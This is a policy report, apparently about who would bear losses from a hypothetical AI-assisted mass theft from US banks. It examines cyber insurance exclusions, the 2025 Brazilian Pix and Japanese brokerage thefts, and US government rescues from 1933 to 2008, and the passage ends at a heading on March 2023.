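Cyber insurers have also written clauses for attacks that hit many customers at once. The best-known are from Chubb, which began separating "widespread events" from "limited impact events" in 2021. Widespread events include attacks that reach many unrelated organizations through a software supplier or a previously unknown flaw. For these, the policy may have a lower limit, a higher deductible or a larger share of the loss for the customer to pay. In the test case, a bank with $10 million of cyber cover but only $2 million for widespread events could claim at most $2 million.

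Chubb's "neglected software" clause reduces cover for customers that are slow to patch. A customer has full cover for 45 days after a flaw with an available fix is published, and then its share of the loss rises in steps for up to a year. The clause wouldn't apply if AI found a previously unknown flaw, or if thieves attacked two weeks after the vendor published a fix. Attacks soon after a fix may become the more common pattern as AI gets faster at turning fixes into attacks. A bank that relies on its vendor to install fixes could fairly object to bearing a larger share of the loss because the vendor took 60 days.

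Most cyber policies exclude failures of infrastructure that the customer doesn't control, such as power, telephone and internet networks. Under such a policy, a bank couldn't claim its lost income if the authorities closed a payment system or its internet provider went down. The exclusion shouldn't affect claims for stolen money. Whether a company that runs the accounts of several hundred banks counts as infrastructure or as an ordinary supplier depends on the policy, and a bank should settle this before buying.

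### The AI exclusions

Insurers started excluding AI by name in 2025 and 2026. ISO's optional form CG 40 47, introduced in January 2026, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The form applies to general liability insurance, which covers things like a customer slipping in the lobby. A bank wouldn't claim for stolen deposits under that policy, so the exclusion wouldn't affect such a claim.

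The insurer Berkley filed a broader exclusion for specialty policies that applies to almost every aspect of AI, including its use, vendor relationships and compliance, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, a summary of a September report by the research organization RAND. If shareholders sued a robbed bank's directors for ignoring warnings about AI, an exclusion like that could leave the directors without cover. In a bond, it would leave the bank without cover for most thefts, because the insurer would only have to show that the thieves had used AI, and soon nearly all of them will.

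The cyber insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). But Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies cover much of it and specialist cover will grow as cyber insurance did.

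RAND found that most insurers had taken no position on AI, though some have added coverage for it. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that expressly covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes. For now, an AI exclusion probably wouldn't defeat most banks' bond claims, but banks should still read the next renewal carefully.

### The size of the market

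Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, expects cyber premiums to reach $16.4 billion worldwide in 2026, including about $10.7 billion in North America, and $17.1 billion in 2027, according to 金融界's *瑞士再保险：预计2026年全球网络安全保险全年保费将达到164亿美元* (2026). The theft in the test case is about six times the world's annual premiums. US insurers collected $9.46 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, up 3.5 percent, according to Beinsure's *US Cyber Insurance Market Grows as Large-Business Claim Severity Doubles* (2026). The average claim by a large business doubled to $4.4 million, compared with an average loss of $212.5 million per bank in the test case. Insurers collect much less for bankers' bonds, probably between $1 billion and $2 billion a year for all American crime insurance of this kind.

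Forecasts of fast growth call for some caution. BNN Bloomberg reported that Munich Re, another reinsurer, expects the cyber insurance market to reach about $28 billion by 2030. Premiums would have to grow about 18 percent a year from Swiss Re's 2027 figure to reach that level, but they are growing about 4 percent now. Officials warn that the risk is rising, yet Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) found that prices had fallen for a fourth year running. According to Wells's *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (2026), Lloyd's rated the adequacy of cyber prices as "Marginal" in May and flagged them as weakening rapidly.

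Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums, and the matching risk, to reinsurers. Outside investors also supply money, partly through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose their principal if a specified disaster happens. Evans (2026) reported in *Third-party reinsurance capital projected for 6% growth to $130bn in 2026* that investors' capital in reinsurance was projected to reach $130 billion, and Beinsure's *ILS capital hits $145 bn* (2026) put catastrophe bonds at $63.4 billion. But nearly all of this money covers hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters.

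Catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks are small and new. In late 2023 the insurer Beazley sold the first one offered to a wide group of investors, for $140 million, and by January 2024 four insurers had raised about $415 million in total. Even if that total has since reached $2 billion, it would be about 3 percent of the catastrophe bond market. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms don't move the stock market. They would want higher interest to cover a theft from several hundred banks, which might well move it.

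Insurance industry estimates of what an extreme event would cost vary widely because they measure different things. The broker Guy Carpenter estimated in 2023 that a once-in-200-years loss would cost cyber insurers between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion, or roughly one to two years of premiums. AIUC, which insures AI systems, put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Lloyd's modeled an attack on a major payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, nearly all of it uninsured.

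The closest thing to a real test of cyber insurers was the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurers would pay 10 to 20 percent. The insurers coped easily, mainly because they covered so little of the loss.

### The argument over correlated losses

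Insurers limit their cover for these losses because a mass theft could ruin them. Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) observed that state-backed attacks could cause losses across an insurer's whole portfolio that threaten its capital. An insurer that covers 100 banks for up to $25 million each and charges each $400,000 a year collects $40 million in premiums, easily enough to pay one full claim a year. If thieves steal at least $25 million from each bank through the same software, the insurer owes $2.5 billion, or more than 62 years of premiums. It would probably fail and pay most of the banks only a fraction of what it owed them. A limit of $5 million per bank for widespread events would cut the bill to $500 million, which the insurer could reinsure.

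Policyholders object that this removes the cover they most need. A bank can absorb a $3 million fraud itself, and buys insurance against an attack that could destroy it in a weekend. Its claim could succeed or fail depending on how many other banks thieves rob at the same time, which it can't predict or control. Policyholders also complain that the exclusions are vague. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) pointed out that the first model clauses didn't define "major detrimental impact", and the 2023 revisions didn't define it either.

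The insurers are right that they can't promise $2.5 billion on $40 million of premiums, which is why some of them want a federal program to take the largest losses. But the policyholders are right to object to an exclusion that depends on who the thieves worked for and how badly they hurt the country, because the bank can't know whether it is covered until a court decides. With a lower limit for widespread events, the bank would at least know in advance how much it would get, so it could hold more capital or buy more cover.

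Most bonds don't yet have widespread-event limits, but insurers could add them quickly after a mass theft. When ransomware losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, cyber insurers raised prices sharply and cut coverage limits within about a year. Banks that survived the first theft would probably have much less cover for a second after their next renewal.

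## What happened in Brazil and Japan when many firms were robbed at once

Nobody has carried out a theft like the test case, but Brazil and Japan both had smaller versions in 2025. In Brazil, thieves got in through companies that connect small financial institutions to the payment system and drained the institutions' own accounts. In Japan, thieves logged in as customers of more than a dozen brokerages and traded with the customers' money. The firms bore losses in both countries, and in Japan some customers did too. Neither an industry fund nor a government seems to have paid anything.

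### The theft through C&M Software

Brazil's central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that works day and night and carries about 27 percent of the country's retail payments, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Financial Stability Report* (2025). Institutions settle these payments with money from their accounts at the central bank. Many small institutions pay a technology company to connect them to the system, and C&M Software did this for around two dozen.

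On Monday, June 30, 2025, thieves used the credentials of C&M's clients to send Pix payments from the clients' accounts. They didn't have to find a software flaw because a C&M employee had sold them access, according to LACNIC (2025), the registry that allocates internet addresses in Latin America. Police put the price at about 15,000 reais, or $2,700.

One victim was BMP, a financial company that provides banking services to other firms. It told Reuters that the thieves had reached the reserve accounts of BMP and five other institutions, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyberattack on Brazil Tech Provider Hits Reserve Accounts of Some Financial Institutions* (2025). BMP said that no client's balance had changed and that it had enough collateral to cover the loss. As at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, the thieves took the institution's own cash.

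Estimates of the total differ by a factor of more than seven.

| Estimate | Reais | Dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest early reports | 400 million | $72 million | All victims |
| BMP's first statement | 400 million | $72 million | BMP alone |
| BMP's report to the police | About 540 million | $97 million | BMP alone |
| Central bank's preliminary estimate | 800 million | $144 million | Eight institutions |
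| Digital Watch | Over 1 billion | $180 million | All victims |
| Highest early reports | 3 billion | $550 million | All victims |

Most of these figures come from LACNIC, and the fifth comes from Digital Watch's *Hackers steal $180M in Brazil’s biggest bank breach*. The lowest total is too low, because it equals the loss that BMP alone first reported. Two other banks told police they had lost $19 million and $9 million. Adding BMP's $97 million brings the total for the three institutions to $125 million, which is fairly close to the central bank's estimate.

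The highest total looks unlikely. It would mean that the other victims lost more than $400 million without reporting it, and an official close to the investigation told Reuters that the sums didn't reach billions of reais. The police wouldn't give a figure, though one of their directors called the theft the largest such crime in Brazil's history, according to Correio Braziliense (2025).

BMP had recovered about $29 million by July 3, which was 40 percent of its first estimate of the loss but 30 percent of the loss it reported to the police. The thieves had moved money through cryptocurrency platforms, some of which froze suspicious transactions and returned part of the money.

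### Shutting off the supplier

The central bank ordered C&M to shut off institutions' access to the infrastructure it ran, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This protected the remaining money, but it also cut off the clients that the thieves hadn't robbed, which were about two-thirds of C&M's clients if the estimate of eight victims is right. Within days the central bank let C&M resume a limited service during the daytime on business days, for clients that agreed to it. The central bank also suspended several payment firms from Pix on suspicion that they had received stolen money.

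American regulators would face the same choice in the test case, where several hundred banks depend on the supplier. Leaving it connected might let the thieves continue, but shutting it off would mean customers of all those banks couldn't make payments on Monday, which could easily start a run.

### The attack through Sinqia

Two months later, on August 29, 2025, thieves used an IT vendor's credentials to break into Sinqia, another company that connects institutions to Pix.

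The first reports put the theft at 420 million reais, with 380 million from HSBC's Brazilian operations and 40 million from Artta, a small lender. Sinqia's parent company, Evertec, then told American regulators that the thieves had sent about 710 million reais ($130 million) in unauthorized payments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Brazilian Fintech Giant Sinqia Reveals $130m Heist Attempt*. The central bank froze 350 million of that, according to CyberInsider. HSBC said the attack hadn't affected customers' money or data, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix* (2025).

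The authorities stopped about half of the money, which is much better than one might expect on an instant payment system. Brazil has the advantage that its central bank runs Pix and can see every payment. Pix also has a procedure for freezing and returning money sent by fraud, whereas the American instant payment systems give the sending bank no right of return. Even if American banks did as well as Brazil's central bank, thieves in the test case could still keep $100 billion by sending out about $197 billion.

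In the first days, HSBC, Artta and Sinqia didn't say how they would share the remaining 360 million reais (about $66 million). HSBC could easily absorb all of it, but a larger share could have caused Artta much more trouble.

### Brazil's new rules

On September 5, a week after the Sinqia attack, the central bank limited each transfer to 15,000 reais for payment firms it hadn't yet licensed and for institutions that connect through outside technology providers. Under that limit, the Sinqia thieves would have needed more than 47,000 transfers to send 710 million reais. Such limits are crude and annoy legitimate businesses, but they address the thieves' hardest problem, getting the money out.

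On the same day it issued Resolution 498, which set stricter requirements for the technology providers. This left a gap. Institutions that used a provider now had tougher security rules than those that connected on their own, as the central bank admitted in Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 88/2025–CMN* (2025), the proposal for a second round of rules. The second round covered both groups and gave them until March 1, 2026 to comply. Among other things, the proposal called for:

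- isolating the systems that handle Pix from everything else the institution runs;
- keeping the institution's private keys, which it uses to sign payments, out of the hands of outside providers;
- hiring independent testers to try to break in at least once a year;
- controlling outside connections more closely at night and on days when banks are closed.

The second item deals most directly with C&M, because a supplier's employee can't sell the power to sign a bank's payments if the supplier never has the key. The central bank later gave itself the power to demand more capital from a provider at any time, according to SB24Horas. The capital matters for who pays, because a small software company can owe its clients far more than it is worth.

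The attacks have continued. The central bank recorded 99 cyber incidents in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and most involved fraud (Jornal de Brasília, *BC registra 99 incidentes cibernéticos até setembro*, 2026). In an earlier count, 49 of 68 incidents were attempts to take money (Shinohara, *Incidentes cibernéticos batem recorde no sistema financeiro, e BC prepara medidas*, 2026). These counts don't show whether the new rules failed, because they include attempts that took nothing and institutions may be reporting more incidents. By July, the central bank was considering restricting access to Pix for institutions with weak security (Bahia Notícias, *BC estuda limitar acesso ao Pix a instituições mais vulneráveis*).

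### Japan's hijacked brokerage accounts

In Japan, from about March 2025, thieves sent brokerage customers emails and text messages that led them to copies of their brokerages' websites, and collected the login details the customers typed in. Many brokerages had added one-time passwords as a second check, but the fake sites asked for those too, and the thieves used them immediately.

The thieves usually sold the customer's shares and used the proceeds to buy shares in small companies, Japanese or foreign, rather than withdrawing money. These purchases could push up the price of a thinly traded share, letting someone who already owned it sell at the higher price. The victim was left holding the shares when the price fell.

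Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), counts unauthorized logins each month and how many led to trades. The table combines the agency's figures in 金融庁's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026) with its November 13 update, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件 前月の3件から急増、売却額は約48億円* (2026). The figures are provisional, and the agency sometimes revises earlier months slightly.

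| Month | Logins, 2025 | Led to trades, 2025 | Logins, 2026 | Led to trades, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 144 | 69 | 329 | 146 |
| February | 97 | 34 | 216 | 171 |
| March | 2,321 | 935 | 158 | 121 |
| April | 5,490 | 3,033 | 340 | 101 |
| May | 3,404 | 2,440 | 222 | 106 |
| June | 1,864 | 920 | 171 | 104 |
| July | 1,098 | 929 | 18 | 5 |
| August | 1,448 | 654 | 42 | 25 |
| September | 325 | 195 | 43 | 3 |
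| October | 776 | 375 | 168 | 139 |
| November | 363 | 157 | Not yet available | Not yet available |
| December | 382 | 116 | Not yet available | Not yet available |

About half of the cases that led to trades happened in April and May 2025. In May, the thieves traded in accounts at 16 firms. By the end of October 2026, they had sold ¥441.9 billion of securities (about $3 billion) and bought ¥386.9 billion.

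The first of those figures is not the amount stolen, though people often quote it that way. Suppose thieves sell a customer's ¥4 million index fund and put the money into a small company's shares, which fall by 60 percent. They sell those shares for ¥1.6 million and buy shares in another small company. The agency's table would show ¥5.6 million sold and ¥5.6 million bought, though the customer has lost ¥2.4 million so far. Sales averaged about ¥41 million per case, probably more than most of the victims had in their accounts, so the thieves must often have traded the same money several times.

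The thieves' purchases totaled ¥386.9 billion, or about $2.6 billion, which is a rough ceiling on the loss. The loss would have been that large only if everything they bought had become worthless, so it was probably far smaller.

### Why the brokerages paid

The brokerages' contracts put the loss on the customer. Under the terms of GMO Click Securities, an online brokerage whose terms are typical, the firm treats a trade as the customer's own if the login details match and it accepts the order (GMOクリック証券, *「オンライントレード取扱規程」新旧対照表*, 2026). The firm kept this clause when it revised its terms in June 2026, more than a year after the worst of the thefts.

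Japan has neither a general law like Regulation E nor a specific law for securities accounts that would override such a clause. It does have a depositor protection law for cash cards, which legislators passed about 20 years ago after criminals forged bank cards and banks and customers argued over who should bear the losses. In a 2025 seminar, *証券口座乗っ取りにおける認証システムと補償の問題*, 松本 compared that dispute with the one over hijacked brokerage accounts.

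Public pressure helped persuade the brokerages to pay. Victims went to the newspapers, and then finance minister Katsunobu Kato urged the firms to deal with customers in good faith. On May 2, 2025, ten large brokerages announced through their trade association that they would compensate victims whatever the firms' terms said.

The brokerages offered different amounts of compensation. SMBC Nikko, a traditional brokerage that belongs to a large banking group, examined each case and in principle restored the account to its earlier state, according to SMBC日興証券's *フィッシング詐欺等による不正アクセス被害への補償対応について* (2025). The large online brokerages reportedly offered half of the loss in cash.

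The gap between restoring an account and paying half the loss in cash could be even wider because Japanese shares rose by more than a third between early April and late August 2025. If thieves sold a ¥4 million fund at the April low, a firm that restored the account in August would have had to pay well over ¥5 million to buy the fund back. A customer who instead received half of the original loss in cash also missed the gain.

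The online firms could argue that their customers had typed passwords into fake websites and that the firms' own systems had worked as designed. They also charge very low commissions, partly because they leave more to the customer. The customers could answer that the firms had chosen a login that criminals could copy and had been slow to require anything better. Both sides are partly right, but the customers could do much less to prevent the thefts. A customer can lose half of their savings through about a minute of carelessness on a convincing fake website, while a brokerage chooses the login system for millions of people.

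The promise was also temporary. SMBC Nikko made a second login check compulsory in stages from June 2025. It decides claims for later thefts case by case and may refuse to pay depending on how the customer handled passwords and security settings. Regulation E wouldn't let an American bank refuse on those grounds.

### New logins and new disputes

Japanese regulators concentrated on preventing further thefts. In July 2025 the FSA and the Japan Securities Dealers Association proposed tougher standards for online trading. 谷 (2025), in *今後の証券業界において求められる不正アクセス等防止策とは*, describes the proposal and notes that similar hijackings had happened earlier in the United States. The final guidelines call for logins that resist phishing, such as passkeys, which a customer can't type into a fake site. The FSA told firms they could omit these logins only where a system didn't allow trades, withdrawals or changes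 to the linked bank account (金融庁, 2025).

The new logins seemed to be working by the summer of 2026. Then in October the number of cases that led to trades rose from 3 to 139, across ten firms, with ¥4.8 billion of sales. The FSA hasn't explained the rise. According to FORSMILE's *【証券会社から「パスキーの必須化」「お取引制限」のメールが届いたら】リンクは開かず、ブックマークか公式アプリで確認する* (2026), an anti-phishing group warned in November of fake emails telling customers that passkeys had become compulsory. Nobody has shown that these emails caused the October cases.

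SMBC Nikko's *パスキー等を保存している「Apple Account」や「Google アカウント」の乗っ取り被害にご注意ください* (2026) had already warned that a thief might also get in by taking over a customer's Apple or Google account and using the passkeys stored there. It pointed out that such a theft doesn't involve a break-in to the firm's own systems. That is true, but a brokerage would also use this argument to refuse compensation.

Customers didn't have to argue for repayment when the weakness was on the firm's side. In October 2026, intruders got into TradeWorks, a supplier to the brokerage Iwai Cosmo, and placed orders in seven customers' accounts. Orders in five of the accounts went through. Iwai Cosmo restored the accounts at no cost to the customers, as reported by 三村 (2026) in *岩井コスモ証券、サイバー攻撃で7口座に不正売買注文・5口座で約定*. Of the Japanese cases, this is the most like the test case in how the thieves got in, but repaying five customers is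 much easier than repaying the victims of a mass theft.

A much larger dispute has started at Rakuten Securities, one of the biggest online brokerages, over leaked data rather than stolen money. The leak exposed personal details of about 4.41 million people, and only the customer codes and login IDs for another 11.98 million accounts, according to ケータイ Watch's *楽天証券の情報漏えい、個人情報は約441万件に ログインIDのみは約1198万口座* (2026). More than 15,000 people registered to join a group lawsuit within two days of a lawyer opening a website for it, according to FNNプライムオンライン's *楽天証券の情報流出で集団訴訟へ 1万5000人以上がウェブサイトに参加登録 弁護士「情報の扱いがずさん」* (2026).

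The leak could change who pays for later thefts. If criminals use the leaked details to write more convincing emails to Rakuten's customers, the firm will find it harder to blame customers who are fooled and to defend paying only half of their losses.

### Whether AI played a part

AI has no documented role in any of the 2025 thefts. In Brazil the thieves bought or stole credentials. In its stability report, the central bank blamed weak controls at institutions and their suppliers, as well as criminal groups that knew the system well and recruited employees. In Japan the FSA attributed the thefts mainly to phishing sites. Criminals may have used AI to write the phishing messages, since fluent Japanese used to be an obstacle for foreign fraudsters, but the agency doesn't mention AI.

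In one October 2026 case, someone made 16 trades in an investor's currency account in 19 seconds and lost about ¥550,000, as reported by 신 (2026), in *[글로벌 해킹 비상②]고객 정보로 678억 요구…日GMO, 13억 현상금 맞불*. That speed doesn't show that AI was used, because simple trading software has been able to trade that fast for decades.

These thefts show what criminals could do without much help from AI. The C&M thieves had to find an employee willing to sell a login at a company that served two dozen institutions. An AI model that found flaws in such a company's software would make the employee unnecessary. In Japan the thieves had to trick customers one at a time, so the thefts took months and the brokerages had time to change their logins. Thieves who came in through shared software wouldn't give brokerages that time.

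### Why the funds and the taxpayers didn't pay

The two countries' losses fell mostly on firms that could bear them.

| | Brazil, C&M | Brazil, Sinqia | Japan, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About $144 million | About $130 million | At most about $2.6 billion |
| Duration | About a day | About a day | 22 months so far |
| Firms | About 8 | 2 | 16 in the worst month |
| Whose accounts | The institutions' own | The institutions' own | Customers' |
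| Who paid | The institutions | Not fully disclosed | Brokerages and customers |

Brazil's equivalent of the FDIC is the Credit Guarantee Fund (FGC), which banks fund. It compensates depositors when a bank fails, and the C&M and Sinqia thefts don't appear to have made any bank fail. The C&M loss averaged only about $18 million for each of the eight institutions, and even BMP, which lost far more than the average, said its collateral was enough to cover its loss.

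The size of the C&M theft alone wouldn't have been a problem for the FGC. After the central bank closed Banco Master in November 2025 over bad assets and suspected fraud, the fund handled about 40 billion reais of claims, 50 times the central bank's estimate for C&M.

Gaps in the coverage of Brazil's deposit insurance fund, the FGC, might have been a problem. The FGC doesn't cover balances at payment firms or loans to companies like BMP, so some of the institutions most exposed to a supplier like C&M are outside it. Payment firms have to back their customers' balances with money at the central bank or with government bonds, so a large enough theft from a firm's central bank account could take the money backing those balances, which no insurance fund protects.

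On October 26, 2026, the fund itself discovered that intruders had got into its process for paying claims and reached data on investors it had compensated, according to Jornal de Brasília's *FGC sofre ataque que dá acesso a dados de investidores indenizados* (2026). If the FDIC had to pay the customers of several hundred robbed banks, criminals would have good reason to attack those payments.

In Japan, an investor protection fund pays up to ¥10 million per customer when a brokerage fails and can't return customers' assets. Like SIPC, it doesn't pay for a theft from a firm that survives, and no brokerage failed. Nomura, the largest, had a good year to March 2025, earning about ¥340 billion, nearly enough to cover every purchase the thieves made at all the firms in 22 months.

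Neither government had much reason to offer public money. The firms were solvent, and the Brazilian central bank concluded in November 2025 that there was no relevant risk to financial stability. In Brazil, the thieves took money from accounts at the central bank itself, but it doesn't appear to have refunded anyone.

The test case is nearly 700 times the size of the C&M theft, and the average loss per bank is about 12 times as large. The Japanese brokerages paid partly because the publicity would have cost them more than the refunds. An insolvent bank couldn't pay, even if the finance minister asked it to.

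## Emergency rescues from 1933 to the 2020s

If a mass theft caused losses that the FDIC, SIPC and private insurers couldn't cover, the victims would ask the federal government for help, and they could cite many precedents. The table lists eight rescues and the number of days from the event that set off each crisis to the main government action.

| Rescue | What broke | Power that already existed | What was new | Days | Sum | Who finally paid |
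|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933, banks | Runs spread across the country | A wartime law on banking; federal loans to banks | Federal purchases of bank shares; emergency currency | 20 to the bank closure, 23 to the act | $1.17 billion of shares | Banks bought back nearly all the shares; depositors at failed banks took losses |
| 1989, savings and loans | Their deposit insurer was insolvent | Premiums and industry-backed bonds | Taxpayers' money for insured depositors | About 950 | $153 billion | Taxpayers 81%, the industry 19% |
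| 2001, airlines | Flights stopped, then passengers stayed away | None for cash grants | $5 billion of cash, $10 billion of loan guarantees | 11 | Nearly $7 billion used | Taxpayers, except for the loans |
| 2001, victims | Thousands of deaths and injuries | Lawsuits | A federal compensation fund | 11 | $7 billion | Taxpayers |
| 2008, banks | Lenders stopped trusting banks | Federal Reserve loans; the FDIC's emergency exception | A $700 billion fund; a higher deposit limit; a guarantee of bank debt | 18 to the act, 29 to the guarantee | $443 billion paid out; $346 billion of debt guaranteed | Taxpayers about $31 billion; banks paid fees for the guarantee |
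| 2023, two banks | A run by uninsured depositors | The same exception; Federal Reserve loans | Loans against bonds at face value | 2 | $16.7 billion | 110 large banks |
| 2024, Change Healthcare | A company that handled medical claims went down | Medicare's power to pay early | A program for the affected providers | 17 | $3.3 billion | The providers, who repaid it |
| 2025, Jaguar Land Rover | A cyberattack stopped car production | Britain's export guarantees | Their use after a cyberattack | 28 | £1.5 billion | The company owes the loan |

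Officials moved fastest in March 2023, when they already had the powers they needed. They took longest in the savings and loan case, which is also the closest to a theft. The loss there could not be repaid, so someone else had to cover it.

### The 1933 bank holiday

On February 14, 1933, Michigan's governor closed the state's banks to keep one Detroit trust company from failing. The closure frightened depositors elsewhere. In the four weeks to March 8, the public's holdings of cash rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30 percent, according to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009). On March 6, about a day and a half after becoming president, Franklin Roosevelt ordered every bank in the country to close.

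Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War, to close the banks, and it was doubtful whether the law gave him that power in peacetime. Congress removed the doubt on March 9 by approving the closure after the fact (Financial History, 2023). The Emergency Banking Act passed the day it was introduced, and many members voted without having had a chance to read it, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. Congress could move so quickly partly because Treasury staff under the previous president had already drafted the bill.

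Regulators sorted the banks into three groups: sound, doubtful and insolvent. Sound banks began reopening on March 13, and by March 15 banks holding 90 percent of the country's banking resources were open. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, about 4,000 never reopened. By the end of the month, people had put back about two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn.

Historians disagree about why the 1933 bank holiday worked. Many credit Roosevelt's radio talk on March 12, in which he told listeners that money was safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. Others think the recovery came later, from the fall in the dollar. Silber argues that the government had in effect insured every deposit in the reopened banks, because the Emergency Banking Act let the Federal Reserve issue currency against any bank asset and Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover the Reserve Banks' losses.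 Silber's account seems the most convincing, because nobody could have properly examined thousands of banks in a week.

The government also bought shares. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, put $1.17 billion into 7,389 banks, and at its peak it supplied about a third of all bank capital, according to the New Bagehot Project's *US Reconstruction Finance Corporation*. By 1957 only two banks still owed it anything. If a bank's losses exceeded its capital, depositors and other creditors had to accept less than they were owed before the corporation would invest.

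A bank holiday would help in the first days after a mass theft by stopping more money from leaving and pausing Regulation E's ten-business-day deadline. The president still has the power to close banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and state authorities can close the others. In 1933 shops gave credit and churches took IOUs, but most people now pay by card, so a week without payments would do much more damage. Regulators would also have to judge which banks were sound from records that the thieves might have changed.

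### The savings and loan insurer

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made mortgage loans. They had a deposit insurer separate from the FDIC. High interest rates and bad property loans ruined hundreds of thrifts, and by the end of 1986 their insurer was insolvent. There were then 441 thrifts, with $113 billion of assets, that had no capital left on their books. The insurer couldn't afford to close them all, so many stayed open and kept losing money.

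In 1987 Congress let the thrift insurer raise money through bonds that the industry was supposed to repay. The bonds had raised only $8.2 billion by the summer of 1989. The insurer was already $75 billion in the red at the end of 1988, according to *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990), an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In August 1989 Congress abolished the insurer, created a new agency to close failed thrifts, and gave that agency $50 billion.

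This wasn't nearly enough. Officials had expected a little over 400 failures, but within a year they expected 700 or 800. By June 1991 they thought the agency's losses might reach $160 billion. Congress had to approve more money three times. Regulators dealt with 1,043 failed thrifts between 1986 and 1995, at a cost of $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

The loss resembles a theft because the money was gone, and lending more to the thrifts would not have brought it back. The government covered the loss only for depositors at failed institutions, and only because it had already insured them. A similar delay could occur in the test case, because an agency without enough money to close insolvent banks tends to leave them open. The first estimate of the loss is also likely to be wrong, especially if nobody trusts the records.

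### September 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government grounded every commercial flight, and when flights resumed many passengers stayed away. Within days, House leaders tried to pass an airline aid bill with $2.5 billion in cash and $12.5 billion in loans and guarantees, but withdrew it after objections. The next version had $5 billion in cash and $10 billion in credit. It passed the Senate 96 to 1 and the House 356 to 54, according to the Eno Center for Transportation (2001), and President George W. Bush signed it on September 22.

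U.S. Congress' *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) gave airlines cash for losses they could document through the end of the year, divided mainly by how many seats each airline flew. Airlines that borrowed had to limit executives' pay. The industry used far less credit than Congress had offered, and total aid came to nearly $7 billion, according to American Action Forum's *Evaluating Assistance to the Airlines*. Part of the case for the cash was that the government had stopped the flights. Banks could make the same argument if the authorities ordered them to disconnect from a hacked supplier, but it would support compensation for lost business, not for stolen deposits.

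The same act created a fund for the physically injured and the families of the dead. It paid $7.049 billion, averaging more than $2 million for each death and nearly $400,000 for each injury, according to *Final Report* by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues. The act set no limit on the total. The fund subtracted life insurance and similar payments from each award, and claimants gave up most of their rights to sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*. The fund opened 14 weeks after the attacks and took until June 2004 to finish about 5,600 awards, while the test case has 12 million consumer victims.

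This is the most generous precedent, but it is a weak one for stolen money because people who had lost only money could not claim. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, told CNNMoney (2011) that it was "unique in American history". Private insurers also paid more than the government did, covering 51 percent of the roughly $38 billion in compensation that the research organization RAND counted from all sources, according to KVIA. In the test case, insurers would pay about 12 percent of the banks' losses.

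### The 2008 crisis

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve used its emergency powers to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Three days later, the Treasury promised up to $50 billion to guarantee money market funds, using a fund that Congress had created in the 1930s to stabilize the dollar.

The Treasury wanted much more and had to ask Congress for it. Its staff had sketched a plan that spring to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, and the first bill was three pages long. On September 29 the House rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 777 points. On October 3 Congress passed a revised bill with $700 billion for the Treasury. The revised bill also added tax breaks and raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000, which small banks wanted and which helped win votes.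 Congress made the higher limit permanent in 2010.

The Treasury then dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets and bought shares in banks instead, much as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had done. It made the first purchases on October 28, 43 days after Lehman failed. It got back about $30 billion more from the banks than it had put in. The whole program still cost taxpayers roughly $31 billion, mostly for aid to struggling homeowners that did not have to be repaid.

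On October 14, 2008, the FDIC announced that it would guarantee new bank debt so that lenders would start lending to banks again. It guaranteed $346 billion at the peak, collected $10.4 billion in fees and paid out only about $150 million on defaults. The guarantee could be cheap because most of the banks were solvent, though lenders doubted it.

### The systemic risk exception

The FDIC based the debt guarantee on the systemic risk exception. The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which often means uninsured depositors share the loss. The exception lets the FDIC spend more when the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

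At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the systemic risk exception in writing, and the Treasury secretary must then approve it after consulting the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on banks. The Treasury secretary has three days to notify Congress, and the GAO must review the decision. A recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

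Officials have invoked the exception six times. Five of those were in 2008 and 2009, and none of the five involved a failed bank. One was a partial guarantee of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets, which never had to pay out. Congress thought officials had used a tool for failed banks too broadly, and in 2010 it limited the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over as receiver.

### The weekend of March 2023

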